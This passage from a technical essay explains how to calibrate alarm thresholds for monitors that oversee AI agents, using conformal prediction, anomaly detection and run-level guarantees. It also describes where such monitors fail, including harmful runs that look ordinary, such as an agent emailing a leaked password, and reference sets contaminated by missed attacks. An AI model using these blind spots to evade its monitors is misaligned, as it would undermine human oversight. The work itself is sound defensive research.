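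In one application, Tong and colleagues used data from the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities. Only 60 of its 6,365 historical observations preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. The error to limit was missing a killing, so these 60 cases correspond to a monitor's benign runs. With half of them held out, no threshold can guarantee a miss rate below about 7.4% at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues suggested a 20% limit on the miss rate for analysts who wanted to misclassify no more than 40% of the other observations. They also proposed repeating the random split and having the resulting classifiers vote. This reduced the other type of error in their experiments, but their proof of the error limit covers only a single split.

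The rule is still in use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, apply it to data arranged in multidimensional arrays, with 10% as the default for both α and δ. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, reach the same calculation in aircraft engineering, where fast approximate models replace slower simulations. Engineers want a separate error estimate for each region of an aircraft, and some regions have little data. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, they found that about 46% of the calibrated models gave prediction intervals that contained the true value less than 90% of the time. For about 10% of the models, the rate was below 86%.

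The correction by Sánchez-Domínguez et al. searches for a stricter rank that achieves a chosen minimum coverage with a chosen confidence. The guarantee is Vovk's result solved for the rank, although they present it as new. Their free software and two reverse calculations are more useful to an operator. One calculation finds the error rate an operator can guarantee for an already calibrated model at a given confidence, and the other finds the smallest calibration set that meets a given goal. If the corrected intervals are too wide to be informative, Sánchez-Domínguez et al. suggest relaxing either the minimum coverage or the confidence. For large calibration sets, the corrected and uncorrected methods give nearly the same result.

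### The cost of looser bounds

Some papers replace the exact binomial calculation with a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value. Vovk proved both versions. In the simpler one, a threshold calibrated for an average rate of ε has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a true rate of at most

ε + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With the 999 calibration examples in Vovk's experiment and ε = δ = 5%, this limit is 8.9%, while the exact calculation gives 6.2%. Vovk mentions a third formula in a remark, which takes the size of ε into account and gives 7.3%.

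The difference is far larger when data are scarce. To guarantee a 5% budget with Hoeffding's formula, the operator must subtract the square-root term from 5% and calibrate at the remainder. At 95% confidence, there is no remainder until n exceeds 599, while the exact method needs only 59 examples. For a 1% budget, Hoeffding's formula needs about 15,000 examples and the exact method needs 299. For 0.1%, they need about 1.5 million and 2,995.

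Hoeffding's inequality gives such a loose bound here because it allows for the most variable case, an event that happens half the time. False alarms are much rarer, and counts of rare events vary less. The exact calculation takes one line in any statistics package, so an operator has little reason to set a threshold with Hoeffding's bound instead. The bound is mainly useful in theory, where it makes it easy to see that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

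### Several thresholds from one calibration set

The high-confidence rule covers one threshold, for a budget fixed in advance, but some operators need more than one. The email system of Bista and colleagues, for example, used one p-value cutoff to clear messages and another to block them. Even if each cutoff has a 95% chance of staying within its budget, the chance that both do may be lower. To account for this, the operator can use δ/2 for each cutoff.

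Bates and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for all cutoffs at once. They replace each conformal p-value with a larger one, called a calibration-conditional p-value. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every cutoff t between 0 and 1, the share of future benign cases with an adjusted p-value of t or less is at most t. An operator can then change the cutoff after seeing the scores, or use the p-values in further statistical tests, without exceeding the overall failure probability δ.

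The conversion relies on the tail positions from the derivation above. It uses a list of limits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest tail position is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on for all n. A conformal p-value of i/(n + 1) then becomes bᵢ. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 10%, the paper's preferred limits raise a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. A bound for that cutoff alone would raise it only to just over 0.031.

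To be useful, valid limits also need to be tight for small p-values, because only those trigger alarms. A standard alternative, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, adds the same amount to every p-value. In this example it would raise the smallest one from 1/1,001 to about 0.04, so a monitor with a 1% budget could never raise an alarm. The limits that Bates and colleagues derive from Simes' inequality raise it only to 0.0046, because they are looser for large p-values. But with the recommended setting, a single test never uses more than about three-quarters of its budget, no matter how many examples there are. A variant that finds the limits by simulation mostly avoids this loss and takes a few seconds to compute for 10,000 examples.

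### Why exchangeability is not enough

The average guarantee needs only exchangeable scores, but the derivation of the beta distribution also assumes that the number of calibration runs in the top share x is binomial. That number may not be binomial if the scores aren't independent.

Suppose a log holds 101 benign runs, all with different scores. The company picks 100 at random for calibration and later monitors the remaining one. The 101 scores are exchangeable, and the chance of a false alarm, averaged over all possible picks, is 5/101. But picking the 100 runs also fixes the remaining run, which either triggers an alarm or doesn't. The false alarm rate is therefore 100% for five of the 101 possible calibration sets and zero for the other 96. This is Bian and Barber's worst case, and no choice of r except abstaining removes it.

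Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a high-confidence guarantee requires the upper quantiles of the calibration scores to be close to those of the true score distribution. Independent sampling ensures this as n grows, but exchangeability doesn't. Vovk notes that shuffling the messages in the email experiment guaranteed that they were exchangeable but didn't guarantee that they were independent.

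The requirement affects what counts as an example. If the company's 100 calibration runs are five attempts at each of 20 tasks, and attempts at the same task get similar scores, it has 20 independent examples rather than 100. That is too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The average guarantee also fails, because these runs aren't exchangeable with a run on a new task. If the tasks are an independent sample, calibrating on one run per task, or on a single score that combines each task's runs, restores both guarantees, provided the operator treats new tasks the same way.

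An operator with few examples may also want to use them for both training and calibration. Some conformal methods allow this, but they can lose the high-confidence guarantee even when the data are independent. Full conformal prediction retrains the model with each new case included, and the jackknife+ retrains it once for each example, leaving that example out. Bian and Barber proved that, without further assumptions, both methods can come arbitrarily close to the worst case as the data set grows. Their proof uses a learning algorithm designed to fail, so ordinary algorithms may do much better, but this isn't guaranteed.

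A third method, CV+, splits the data into K parts and trains K models, each with one part left out. It does have a high-confidence guarantee, but the guarantee is weak for small samples. With 500 examples in five parts, a target error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, Bian and Barber's upper bound on the true error rate is about 40%. Keeping a separate calibration set leaves less data for training but gives a far stronger guarantee on the false alarm rate.

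### Which guarantee to ask for

The choice of guarantee depends partly on how the harm from false alarms grows with their rate. If each false alarm does the same harm, the expected harm depends only on the mean rate, which the average guarantee limits. If the harm jumps when the rate passes some level, it also matters how much the rate varies between calibration sets.

Suppose the company has 199 calibration runs and enough reviewers for 750 false alarms a day, or 1.5% of its benign runs. If it uses the second-highest calibration score as the threshold, the average false alarm rate is exactly 1%, but there is a 20% chance that the true rate is above 1.5%, in which case unread alarms pile up every day. Using the highest score instead lowers that chance to just under 5% and the average false alarm rate to 0.5%, but the monitor will probably miss more harmful runs.

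The number of calibration sets also matters. If a vendor calibrates a separate monitor for each of 1,000 customers, lucky and unlucky sets largely cancel out, so the average guarantee describes the vendor's total workload well, but it doesn't describe any one customer's experience. Bates and colleagues make this argument about a company that buys one expensive set of clean examples and builds a detector on it. The company has only its own data set, so knowing that the method works on average across companies with different data sets gives it little reassurance.

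Vovk concludes that when the data set is small, one may have to settle for the average guarantee, or for no formal guarantee at all. With 19 to 58 benign runs, for instance, an operator who wants a false alarm rate of at most 5% can get an average guarantee but not a high-confidence one at 95%. The operator can still calculate how bad an unlucky calibration set would be. With 19 runs, the true false alarm rate exceeds 14.6% for one calibration set in twenty.

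A high-confidence guarantee also covers only one calibration. If the company recalibrates every month with fresh data at 95% confidence, and each threshold has the full 5% chance of failure, the probability that at least one of the year's twelve thresholds exceeds its false alarm budget is 46%. The chance of at least one failure also grows when separate groups each have their own threshold. For the six classes of power-grid claims described earlier, the average guarantee needed 99 clean examples per class for a 1% budget. To be 95% confident that all six classes stay within budget, the operator can allow each a failure probability of 5%/6, which raises the minimum to 477 examples per class, or 2,862 in total.

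## Inductive conformal anomaly detection

So far, we have taken the scoring function as given and calculated only the threshold. But a company that has never caught its agent leaking a password has no harmful runs to train a classifier on. It can still measure how much a new run differs from the benign runs it has collected. Conformal anomaly detection converts that difference into a conformal p-value, so the company can build the whole monitor from examples of normal behavior.

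The method comes from ship surveillance. The thesis *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications* describes how a few human analysts watch the 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels typically present in the Baltic Sea. An unexpected stop or a departure from the usual route can be a sign of smuggling, hijacking or a drunken crew. Such events are rare, but records of ordinary traffic are plentiful. Rikard Laxhammar, of the defense company Saab, and Göran Falkman, of the University of Skövde in Sweden, presented an early version of their detector in 2010. It had a single threshold that directly set the false alarm rate, whereas earlier methods had many settings to tune and could raise too many false alarms.

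### The conformal anomaly detector

A nonconformity measure is a function A(D, z) that returns a higher number the less a case z resembles the cases in a collection D. A simple example is the distance from z to its nearest neighbor in D.

Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, set out the detector in a few lines. It starts with n − 1 earlier cases, a new case zₙ and an alarm budget α:

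1. Add the new case to the old ones, so that D = {z₁, …, zₙ}.
2. For each case zᵢ, including the new one, calculate aᵢ = A(D without zᵢ, zᵢ).
3. Draw a random number τ evenly between 0 and 1.
4. Calculate p = (number of scores above aₙ + τ × number of scores equal to aₙ) / n.
5. Raise an alarm if p < α.

The p-value in step 4 is "smoothed", which means that the random number breaks ties. The formula has no +1 term because the n cases already include the new case, whose score always ties with itself. This p-value is the randomized one from the discussion of tied scores, with n − 1 reference cases.

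Suppose four earlier runs opened 10, 12, 13 and 15 files, and a new run opens 22. If each run is scored by its nearest-neighbor distance, the five scores are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 7. No score is above 7 and only the new run's equals 7, so p = τ/5, which lies between 0 and 0.2. With a 5% budget, the detector raises an alarm when τ is below 0.25.

If the new run opens 16 files instead, the scores are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and p = (1 + 4τ)/5. The run with 15 files now has a neighbor at distance 1, so its score falls from 2 to 1. Because the new case affects the old scores in this way, all n cases are scored alike, each against the other n − 1. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is therefore equally likely to have any rank, and the false alarm probability is exactly α for any nonconformity measure.

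### What the measure can detect

The choice of measure has no effect on the false alarm guarantee, but it determines which anomalies the detector can find. Laxhammar and Falkman give the example of a ship that follows an ordinary route except for an odd detour at the start. A measure that compares whole tracks averages out the detour. A distance that is normal on the open sea may also be unusually large in a harbor, where ships sail much closer together.

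They addressed both problems with a measure based on the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a case's neighbors are with how crowded the case itself is. The factor is close to 1 inside a cluster, whether the cluster is tight or loose, and higher outside it. The measure slides a window of fixed length along the ship's track, calculates the factor for each stretch and keeps the highest value. (That value can only rise as the journey continues, which helps when a monitor has to judge unfinished runs.)

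Later work tried other measures on the same kind of data. Smith, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2014) used tracks from the radio signals that ships broadcast to compare a nearest-neighbor measure with one based on the estimated density of ordinary tracks in each region. They proposed comparing measures by their average p-value.

An engineer who monitors an agent has similar choices. A measure based on the number of commands in a run could catch an agent stuck in a loop, but it would be unaffected by where the agent sends data. A measure that averages over a 200-step run could hide ten strange steps.

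### Fitting once instead of for every run

The original detector recalculates every score each time a new case arrives. *Conformalized density- and distance-based anomaly detection in time-series data* (2016) lists this heavy computation as one of the detector's main drawbacks. With 1,000 reference runs and a measure that requires training a model, each new run takes 1,001 training rounds. The company's 50,000 benign runs a day would take about 50 million. Nearest-neighbor measures need less computation because they involve no training, which is one reason the ship researchers favored them.

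*Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) introduced the inductive version, which trains only once. The operator divides the benign examples into a proper training set and a calibration set, fits the measure to the training set, and then scores each calibration run and each new run against the training set alone. The p-value is the new run's rank among the calibration scores, as for any other fixed scorer. Each new run requires one score and one lookup in a sorted list.

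Hennhöfer and colleagues developed nonconform, a software package that adds conformal calibration to existing anomaly detectors. They warn that five detectors in a popular library are unsuitable because their scores do not come from a function that stays fixed after training. If a suitable detector is already in service, the package can skip training and calibrate on held-out normal data.

### What a well-calibrated alarm rate means

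Laxhammar and Falkman call their detectors' alarm rate "well-calibrated", meaning it stays close to the chosen budget over time. In *Anomaly Detection*, a chapter in a 2014 book on conformal prediction, Laxhammar writes that this requires independent and identically distributed data and a detector that runs online, processing cases one after another.

In the online setting, every benign case joins the reference set after the detector has scored it. The smoothed p-values are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so each benign case triggers a false alarm independently with probability α. By the law of large numbers, the long-run false alarm rate approaches α. An unlucky starting set has little lasting effect because new cases soon outnumber it.

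With a fixed calibration set, the long-run false alarm rate instead depends on which runs the operator drew, and it follows the beta distribution described earlier. Suppose a company has 199 benign calibration runs, a 1% false alarm budget and 50,000 new benign runs a day. If it adds every new benign run to the reference set, it gets about 500 false alarms a day, and between 463 and 537 on about nine days in ten. If it keeps the original 199 runs fixed, the average over all possible calibration sets is still 500 a day, but nine sets in ten give a daily average somewhere between 90 and 1,180. The company's own average then persists for as long as the set stays fixed.

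The inductive detector can also run online. The operator keeps the fitted measure fixed and adds each new benign score to the calibration list. This takes almost no computation and restores the long-run guarantee.

Laxhammar and Falkman checked the inductive detector's alarm rate on a set of unlabeled vessel tracks and found it well-calibrated, which confirms that the ranking worked as intended. But without labels, they could check only the rate of all alarms, which would be the same whether the alarms pointed to smugglers or to ferries avoiding bad weather.

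### Adding back only the unflagged runs

Keeping the reference set up to date requires someone to decide which new runs are benign. Laxhammar and Falkman warn that adding every run that didn't trigger an alarm will probably bias the set. The benign runs with the highest scores trigger false alarms, so they are never added. The reference set then has too few high scores, which lowers the threshold and causes even more benign runs to trigger alarms.

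If the company replaces its whole calibration set every month with the previous month's unflagged runs, the false alarm rate rises each month. With large sets and a 5% budget, the rate is 5% in the first month. The second month's calibration set lacks the top 5% of benign scores, and the new threshold cuts off another 5% of what remains, so the rate becomes 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. In month k it is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which reaches 46% by the twelfth month. With a 1% budget, the twelfth month's rate is 11.4%.

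If the unflagged runs join the old ones instead of replacing them, the rate rises more slowly. Let N₀ be the starting size of the reference set, N its current size and q the current false alarm rate. The (1 − α)N reference runs below the threshold are spread evenly over the lower 1 − q of the benign distribution. Each added run lands below the threshold, so to keep a share α of the set above it, the threshold has to fall until it passes another α runs on average. This raises q by α(1 − q) / ((1 − α)N) for each added run. Adding up these increases gives

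q = 1 − (1 − α)(N/N₀)^(−α/(1 − α)).

| Size of reference set | False alarm rate, 1% budget | False alarm rate, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 times larger | 3.3% | 15.8% |
| 100 times larger | 5.5% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 times larger | 7.7% | 34.0% |

If the company starts with 1,000 runs, two days of traffic make the reference set about 100 times larger. By then a monitor with a 1% false alarm budget flags about 5.5% of benign runs, or 2,750 a day instead of 500. The monitor does not reveal the error, because about 1% of the reference set still scores above the threshold.

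Laxhammar and Falkman suggest a compromise in which a human labels only the flagged cases, and every case joins the reference set unless the human confirms it as an anomaly. This returns the high-scoring benign runs to the set. It suits the company because its reviewers already read every flagged run. Harmful runs that the monitor missed still get in, and they can make later attacks harder to detect.

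### Dividing 120 examples

The inductive version needs less computation but more data, because the same example can't be used for both fitting and calibration. Suppose the company has only 120 confirmed benign runs and wants a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

| Runs for fitting | Runs for calibration | Smallest p-value | Threshold for average guarantee | Rate that one set in twenty exceeds | Threshold for 95% confidence |
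|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 19 | 5.0% | highest score | 14.6% | none |
| 61 | 59 | 1.7% | 3rd highest | 10.3% | highest score |
| 21 | 99 | 1.0% | 5th highest | 9.0% | 2nd highest |

Using 99 runs for calibration gives the steadiest false alarm rate and is the only split in the table that could support a 1% budget. But it leaves only 21 runs to learn normal behavior from. If the measure tracks 30 features of each run, many ordinary behaviors will be missing from those 21. The average false alarm guarantee still holds, but benign runs with those behaviors get high scores, which raises the threshold, so more harmful runs go undetected.

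The best split therefore depends on how many training examples the measure needs. A simple measure with two or three features may need only a few dozen. A language-model judge with a fixed prompt needs none, so the company could use all 120 runs for calibration.

### Reusing every example

Resampling methods avoid the division by fitting the measure several times, each time leaving out some examples and then scoring those. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, define three families:

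- Leave-one-out methods fit one model for each example, using all the others. With 120 runs, that means 120 models.
- Cross-conformal methods divide the examples into groups. With ten groups, each of ten models learns from 108 runs and scores the other 12.
- Bootstrap methods draw many random samples with replacement, typically 100, and fit a model to each. Any one run is missing from about 37% of the samples, and the models that never saw it provide its score.

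All three produce 120 calibration scores, so the smallest p-value is 1/121. Each comes in two versions. The basic version scores new runs with one final model fitted to all 120 examples. The "plus" version keeps all the models, and compares the new run z with each old run zᵢ under a model s₋ᵢ that did not learn from zᵢ:

p = (1 + number of i for which s₋ᵢ(zᵢ) ≥ s₋ᵢ(z)) / (n + 1).

This saving means losing the exact guarantee. In the original detector, the new case helps determine every old case's score. Here the models learn only from old cases, so the new case is treated differently from them. Hennhöfer and Preisach therefore call the results heuristic approximations to conformal p-values and rely on experiments to show that they work.

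The plus version of leave-one-out has a weaker guarantee, which follows from the counting argument behind the jackknife+. For each pair among the 121 runs, fit a model to the other 119 and count the run with the higher score as the winner. At a 5% budget, the new run triggers an alarm only if it wins at least 115 of its 120 comparisons. Let s be the number of runs that win at least 115. There are s(s − 1)/2 comparisons among these runs, and at least one run fails to win each, so on average each run fails to win at least (s − 1)/2. This average can't exceed five, so s is at most 11. If the runs are exchangeable and the fitting procedure ignores their order, the new run is one of these s runs with probability at most 11/121, or 9.1%.

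In general, the false alarm probability stays below 2α when averaged over data sets, but Bian and Barber showed for the jackknife+ that the rate for a particular data set can be much higher. The basic versions lack even the 2α bound unless the fitting procedure is stable, meaning that leaving out a few examples hardly changes the scores.

Hennhöfer and Preisach compared these methods with the ordinary split on eight public data sets, using a batch procedure that aims to keep false alarms to at most 10% of all alarms. On WBC, a set of 223 medical records, a nearest-neighbor detector caught 7% of anomalies with the split and between 58% and 65% with resampling. On the 6,435 records of the Satellite data, it caught 35% with the split and about 36% with resampling. The gain on WBC was large partly because the batch procedure needs very small p-values. An operator who flags every run with a p-value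 of 5% or less would probably gain less.

Resampling did not always help. With the Isolation Forest detector on another small medical set, the plus version of the bootstrap caught 19% of anomalies, while the split caught 23%. The basic bootstrap also exceeded the error limit once. With a third type of detector on the Musk data, 18.9% of its alarms were false on average, nearly twice the target. The plus version stayed within the limit on the same data, at 7.6%.

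Another way to get finer p-values is to smooth the calibration scores with a kernel density estimate, an option in nonconform that has no finite-sample guarantee. The method places a small bell curve on each calibration score, averages the curves, and takes the area above the new score as the p-value. Suppose the highest of 100 calibration scores is 90, the rest are much lower, and a new run scores 93. The conformal p-value is 1/101. The smoothed p-value is about 1 in 74,000 if the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, and about 1 in 1,500 if they have a standard deviation of 2. The width changes the p-value about fiftyfold, and there are no calibration scores above 90 to show which value is more accurate.

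### Anomalies in the timing of events

An agent's run is a sequence of timed events of different types, such as reading a file or calling a web service. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed CADES, an inductive detector for such sequences, and tested it on server logs and earthquake records.

CADES trains a neural network on normal sequences to predict how often each type of event should occur, given what has happened so far. It uses these predictions to stretch and compress the time axis. If the sequence is normal and the predictions are accurate, events on the new axis occur at random at a steady average rate of one per unit of time. CADES then calculates two nonconformity scores. One measures how far the events' positions depart from an even spread, so it is high when events stop halfway through. The other measures how far the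 gaps between events depart from the exponential distribution that random arrivals would produce, so it is high when the gaps are nearly equal.

Very regular events also make the position score unusually low, so Zhang and colleagues treat both very high and very low scores as suspicious. They double the p-value because there are two directions, and double it again because there are two scores. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 4/(n + 1). A 5% false alarm budget requires at least 79 calibration sequences instead of 19, and a 1% budget requires at least 399 instead of 99.

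For a high-confidence guarantee, CADES multiplies the p-values by a further factor. With a 5% false alarm budget and 90% confidence, it requires roughly 2,300 calibration sequences for a factor of 1.5 and 10,000 for a factor of 1.2. Larger factors reduce the requirement, but never below 294 sequences, and they also make alarms rarer.

CADES had the best average rank by AUROC on eight detection tasks, 1.5 against 3.0 for the best of the seven other methods. Its advantage was clearer with a fixed limit on the false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues report that, with a 5% limit, it caught 98.4% of anomalous sequences in earthquake records from Helmet, California. A competing statistic caught 69.2%, although its AUROC was 0.94.

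### How much the detectors catch

Hennhöfer et al. demonstrated nonconform on the Shuttle data set, using Isolation Forest and 1,000 calibration examples. The detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false, within the chosen limit of 20%. Shuttle is an unusually easy case. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) tested three detectors on eight data sets, including Shuttle. Each batch of 100 cases contained five anomalies, and the limit on the share of alarms that could be false was 10%. Even with 2,000 calibration examples, 17 of the 24 combinations of detector and data set caught fewer than 15% of the anomalies.

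AUROC was a poor guide to which combinations would detect the most anomalies. On the Pendigits data, Isolation Forest had an AUROC of 0.970 but caught only 4.2% of the anomalies. On Satellite, a detector with an AUROC of 0.867 caught 33.5%. Tail recall, defined here as the share of anomalies that score above 99.5% of normal cases, was a much better guide. Its rank correlation with the detection rate across the 24 combinations was 0.92, compared with 0.43 for AUROC.

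The study also distinguishes two causes of low detection rates: too little calibration data and a weak score. With 100 calibration examples, no detector could be expected to catch more than 2.6% of the anomalies, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/101, was about twice as large as five anomalies would need to pass the batch procedure on their own. With 250 examples, this limit no longer applied, and all three detectors caught between 72% and 93% of the anomalies on the Shuttle dataset, but none of the other 21 combinations of detector and dataset caught more than 11.8%. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples typically changed the detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points, while switching detectors on the PageBlocks dataset raised it from 3.2% to 25.0%.

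### Unusual behavior and harmful behavior

An alarm from any of these detectors means that a run is unusual by the chosen measure. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) describes one minus the p-value as the confidence that a case is anomalous, but about 500 of the company's benign runs reach 99% confidence every day. These might include a run for the first customer to work in a rare programming language, or one in which an agent had to retry a failed download forty times.

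The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful runs that look ordinary. Suppose the agent often reads a configuration file and then emails a summary to a colleague. One day the file contains a password, and the agent includes it in the email. A measure based on the number and order of actions gives this run the same score as hundreds of benign ones. To catch the leak, the measure would have to examine the email's contents, and an engineer would design it to do that only after thinking about how an agent might cause harm.

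The engineer can't tell from benign data whether the measure is a good one. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out in *Beyond Validity* that an operator can use the sample sizes and the error limit to rule out a design, for instance because it has too few calibration examples. To confirm that a design detects enough anomalies, the operator needs labeled anomalies, and later anomalies may not resemble them. If the company stages fifty password leaks and the monitor catches forty, the company has evidence about how well the monitor detects similar leaks, but not about whether it would detect an agent deleting a customer's backups.

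## Controlling false alarms over a whole run

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume that a monitor scores each run once. Many monitors instead score an agent after every step, so that they can raise an alarm before the run ends. Each step adds another chance of a false alarm, so the probability that a benign run triggers at least one alarm, called the any-alarm rate, can be far higher than the false alarm rate of a single step.

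Suppose each of the K steps in a benign run triggers a false alarm with probability p. If the steps are independent, the any-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

When p is 5%, Gao calculates an any-alarm rate of 22.6% for 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn then Bet* that agents now run for hundreds of steps. At 200 steps, even a per-step rate of 0.1% gives an any-alarm rate of 18%.

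Steps in a real run are rarely independent, and without independence the any-alarm rate can lie anywhere between p and Kp (capped at 100%). It equals p if the same runs trigger an alarm at every step, and Kp if no run triggers more than one alarm. For ten steps at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%. Gao notes that more step-level test data can't narrow this range, because the data measure the alarm rate at each step rather than over a whole run.

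*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports this problem with a probe that predicts whether an agent is about to reveal a secret. A second agent asks for the secret over as many as 20 rounds, and the probe reads the first agent's activations before each output. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls to the model, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret in one model's test episodes. But those episodes averaged about 20 scored calls each, and halting the agent at any alarm would have stopped most of the benign episodes. Adding a second check that read the text did not solve this.

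One remedy is to divide the allowed false alarm rate among the steps. For a 5% any-alarm rate over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and the upper bound Kp guarantees that the total is at most 5%. But setting a separate threshold for each step requires at least 399 calibration runs, and the operator has to know the maximum number of steps in advance. The thresholds are also stricter than necessary when false alarms cluster in a few runs, because the any-alarm rate is then below 5%.

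### Ranking the highest score of each run

A better remedy is to calibrate on the highest step score of each run, because a monitor with a fixed threshold raises at least one alarm during a run exactly when that score is above the threshold. The operator records this run maximum for each of n benign calibration runs and sets the threshold to the r-th largest, where r is α(n + 1) rounded down. If a new benign run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its maximum is exchangeable with theirs, and the any-alarm rate is at most r/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

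Each whole run counts as one case, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, and runs can differ in length. For a 5% limit on the false alarm rate, 19 runs are enough.

Suppose the company has 100 benign runs of 20 steps each. A 5% threshold for single steps would be the 100th highest of the 2,000 step scores, with 99 steps above it. If those 99 steps came from 55 different runs, the threshold would have flagged 55 of the 100 runs. To set a 5% threshold for whole runs, the company takes the highest score from each run and uses the fifth highest of those 100 scores, which only four runs exceed.

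The any-alarm rate is the fraction of runs with at least one alarm. A benign run counts only once, though it may produce several alarms if the monitor blocks an action and lets the agent continue. Blocking also changes the rest of the run, which may no longer resemble the calibration runs. The bound on the any-alarm rate still holds, because the monitor doesn't affect the run until the first alarm.

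A run-level guarantee limits the reviewers' work only if it bounds the alarms themselves. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers agents in which each step produces a set of possible labels, and bounds the probability that at least one set omits the true label. An operator can't observe that error without knowing the true labels, but can observe how often the agent escalates a step to a human, for instance because the set doesn't contain exactly one label. The two rates generally differ, so bounding the error rate doesn't bound the escalation rate.

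### Judging a run before it ends

Calibration uses complete runs, but the monitor must judge incomplete ones. In their work on ship tracks, Laxhammar and Falkman identified that this is safe if the score never falls as the track gets longer. An unfinished run that crosses the threshold will then still be above it at the end, so checking early adds no false alarms beyond those from a single check at the end. The highest score so far meets this condition.

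A run's average step score can fall as the run continues, so calibrating on the averages of finished runs can miss false alarms that a live monitor would raise earlier. For example, a benign run that opens with one odd step might have an average of 90 after that step and 20 by the end. The calibration data would record a 20, but a live monitor would raise an alarm at 90. The company can still use averages if it calibrates on the highest value the running average reaches in each run. The same method works for any quantity the monitor can calculate from the steps so far.

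*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a detector that reads a video file piece by piece to judge whether it is AI-generated. One quantile of the final running maximum bounds the false alarm rate for the whole viewing. The bound covers only the total, so false alarms may be unevenly spread.

Long runs may account for most of the false alarms. Suppose 80% of benign runs have 10 steps and 20% have 200, and every step has the same independent chance of exceeding the threshold. If 5% of all benign runs raise at least one alarm, the rate is about 1.1% for the short runs and 20% for the long ones. A customer who mostly assigns long tasks would see false alarms in far more than 5% of benign runs.

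A single threshold also doesn't account for regular changes in scores over time. If benign runs usually score higher in their first few steps, those steps raise the threshold for the whole run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot failures, uses a threshold that changes with time, based on the typical score of successful runs at each moment and the usual spread around it. For each calibration run, the method records the largest deviation from the typical score, measured in units of that spread, and then ranks these maxima. The any-alarm guarantee holds as before if the runs are exchangeable, but according to the study, they are only approximately exchangeable for tasks the robot has not seen.

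The operator must choose the shape of such a threshold without looking at the runs used to calibrate it, and a bad shape can make the threshold far higher than necessary at some steps. Suppose the shape makes the threshold at step 1 one-hundredth of the threshold at step 2, but benign scores are always exactly 1 at both steps. To avoid false alarms at step 1, calibration has to raise the threshold there to 1, which raises it to 100 at step 2. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this example.

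### What counts as one example

The method ranks whole runs, so the sample size is the number of runs, not the number of steps. Three runs of 200 steps give three run maxima, far fewer than the 19 needed to guarantee an average false alarm rate of at most 5%, or the 59 independent ones needed for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%.

Several attempts at one task also count as only one example. Gao therefore uses the highest score among a task's benign attempts. In one test with ten attempts per task, a 5% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence would take 59 tasks, or 590 runs if every attempt were benign.

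Grouping attempts also changes what the budget covers. With ten attempts per task, the guarantee limits the probability that at least one benign attempt triggers an alarm. This limit suits a company that retries tasks automatically and pays for one review per task, but it is too strict for one whose agent tries each task once. Gao stresses that the operator has to choose the grouping before calibrating. An operator who calibrates on single attempts and later allows ten per task gives each task ten chances of a false alarm.

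A task can contain both benign and harmful attempts. Gao counts such a task twice, using its highest benign score for the false alarm rate and its highest harmful score for the detection rate. Dropping mixed tasks from the calibration set would remove the benign attempts made under the same conditions as the harmful ones, and these benign attempts may well have high scores.

### One threshold set in two ways

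Schirmer and colleagues built a monitor that applies one threshold to every step of a language model's output, where a step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation. They set the threshold in two ways, one for each kind of guarantee.

The first is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. It limits the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the threshold rises. Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on calibration run i at threshold t, and B the largest loss possible. The operator uses the lowest threshold for which

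(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here B stands in for the unknown loss on the next run. An operator who already knew that loss could choose the lowest threshold, t*, at which the average loss over all n + 1 runs is at most α. This t* depends on the collection of runs but not on which one is new, so by exchangeability the expected loss on the new run at t* is the average over the collection, which is at most α. The real threshold is never lower than t*, because it is computed with the largest possible loss for the new run. The loss at the real threshold is therefore no greater than at t*, and its expected value is also at most α.

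For false alarms, the loss is 1 if the run maximum is above t and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. The condition becomes

(1 + number of run maxima above t) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

At most r − 1 run maxima can then lie above the threshold, and the lowest threshold that allows this is the r-th largest run maximum. The first version of Schirmer and colleagues' monitor therefore gives the same alarms as a conformal p-value calculated on run maxima.

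The general formula also applies to other losses. A company that lets its agent continue after an alarm might want to limit the average number of false alarms per run, counting at most five for any one run. With B = 5 and a limit of 0.1 false alarms per run, it needs at least 49 benign runs.

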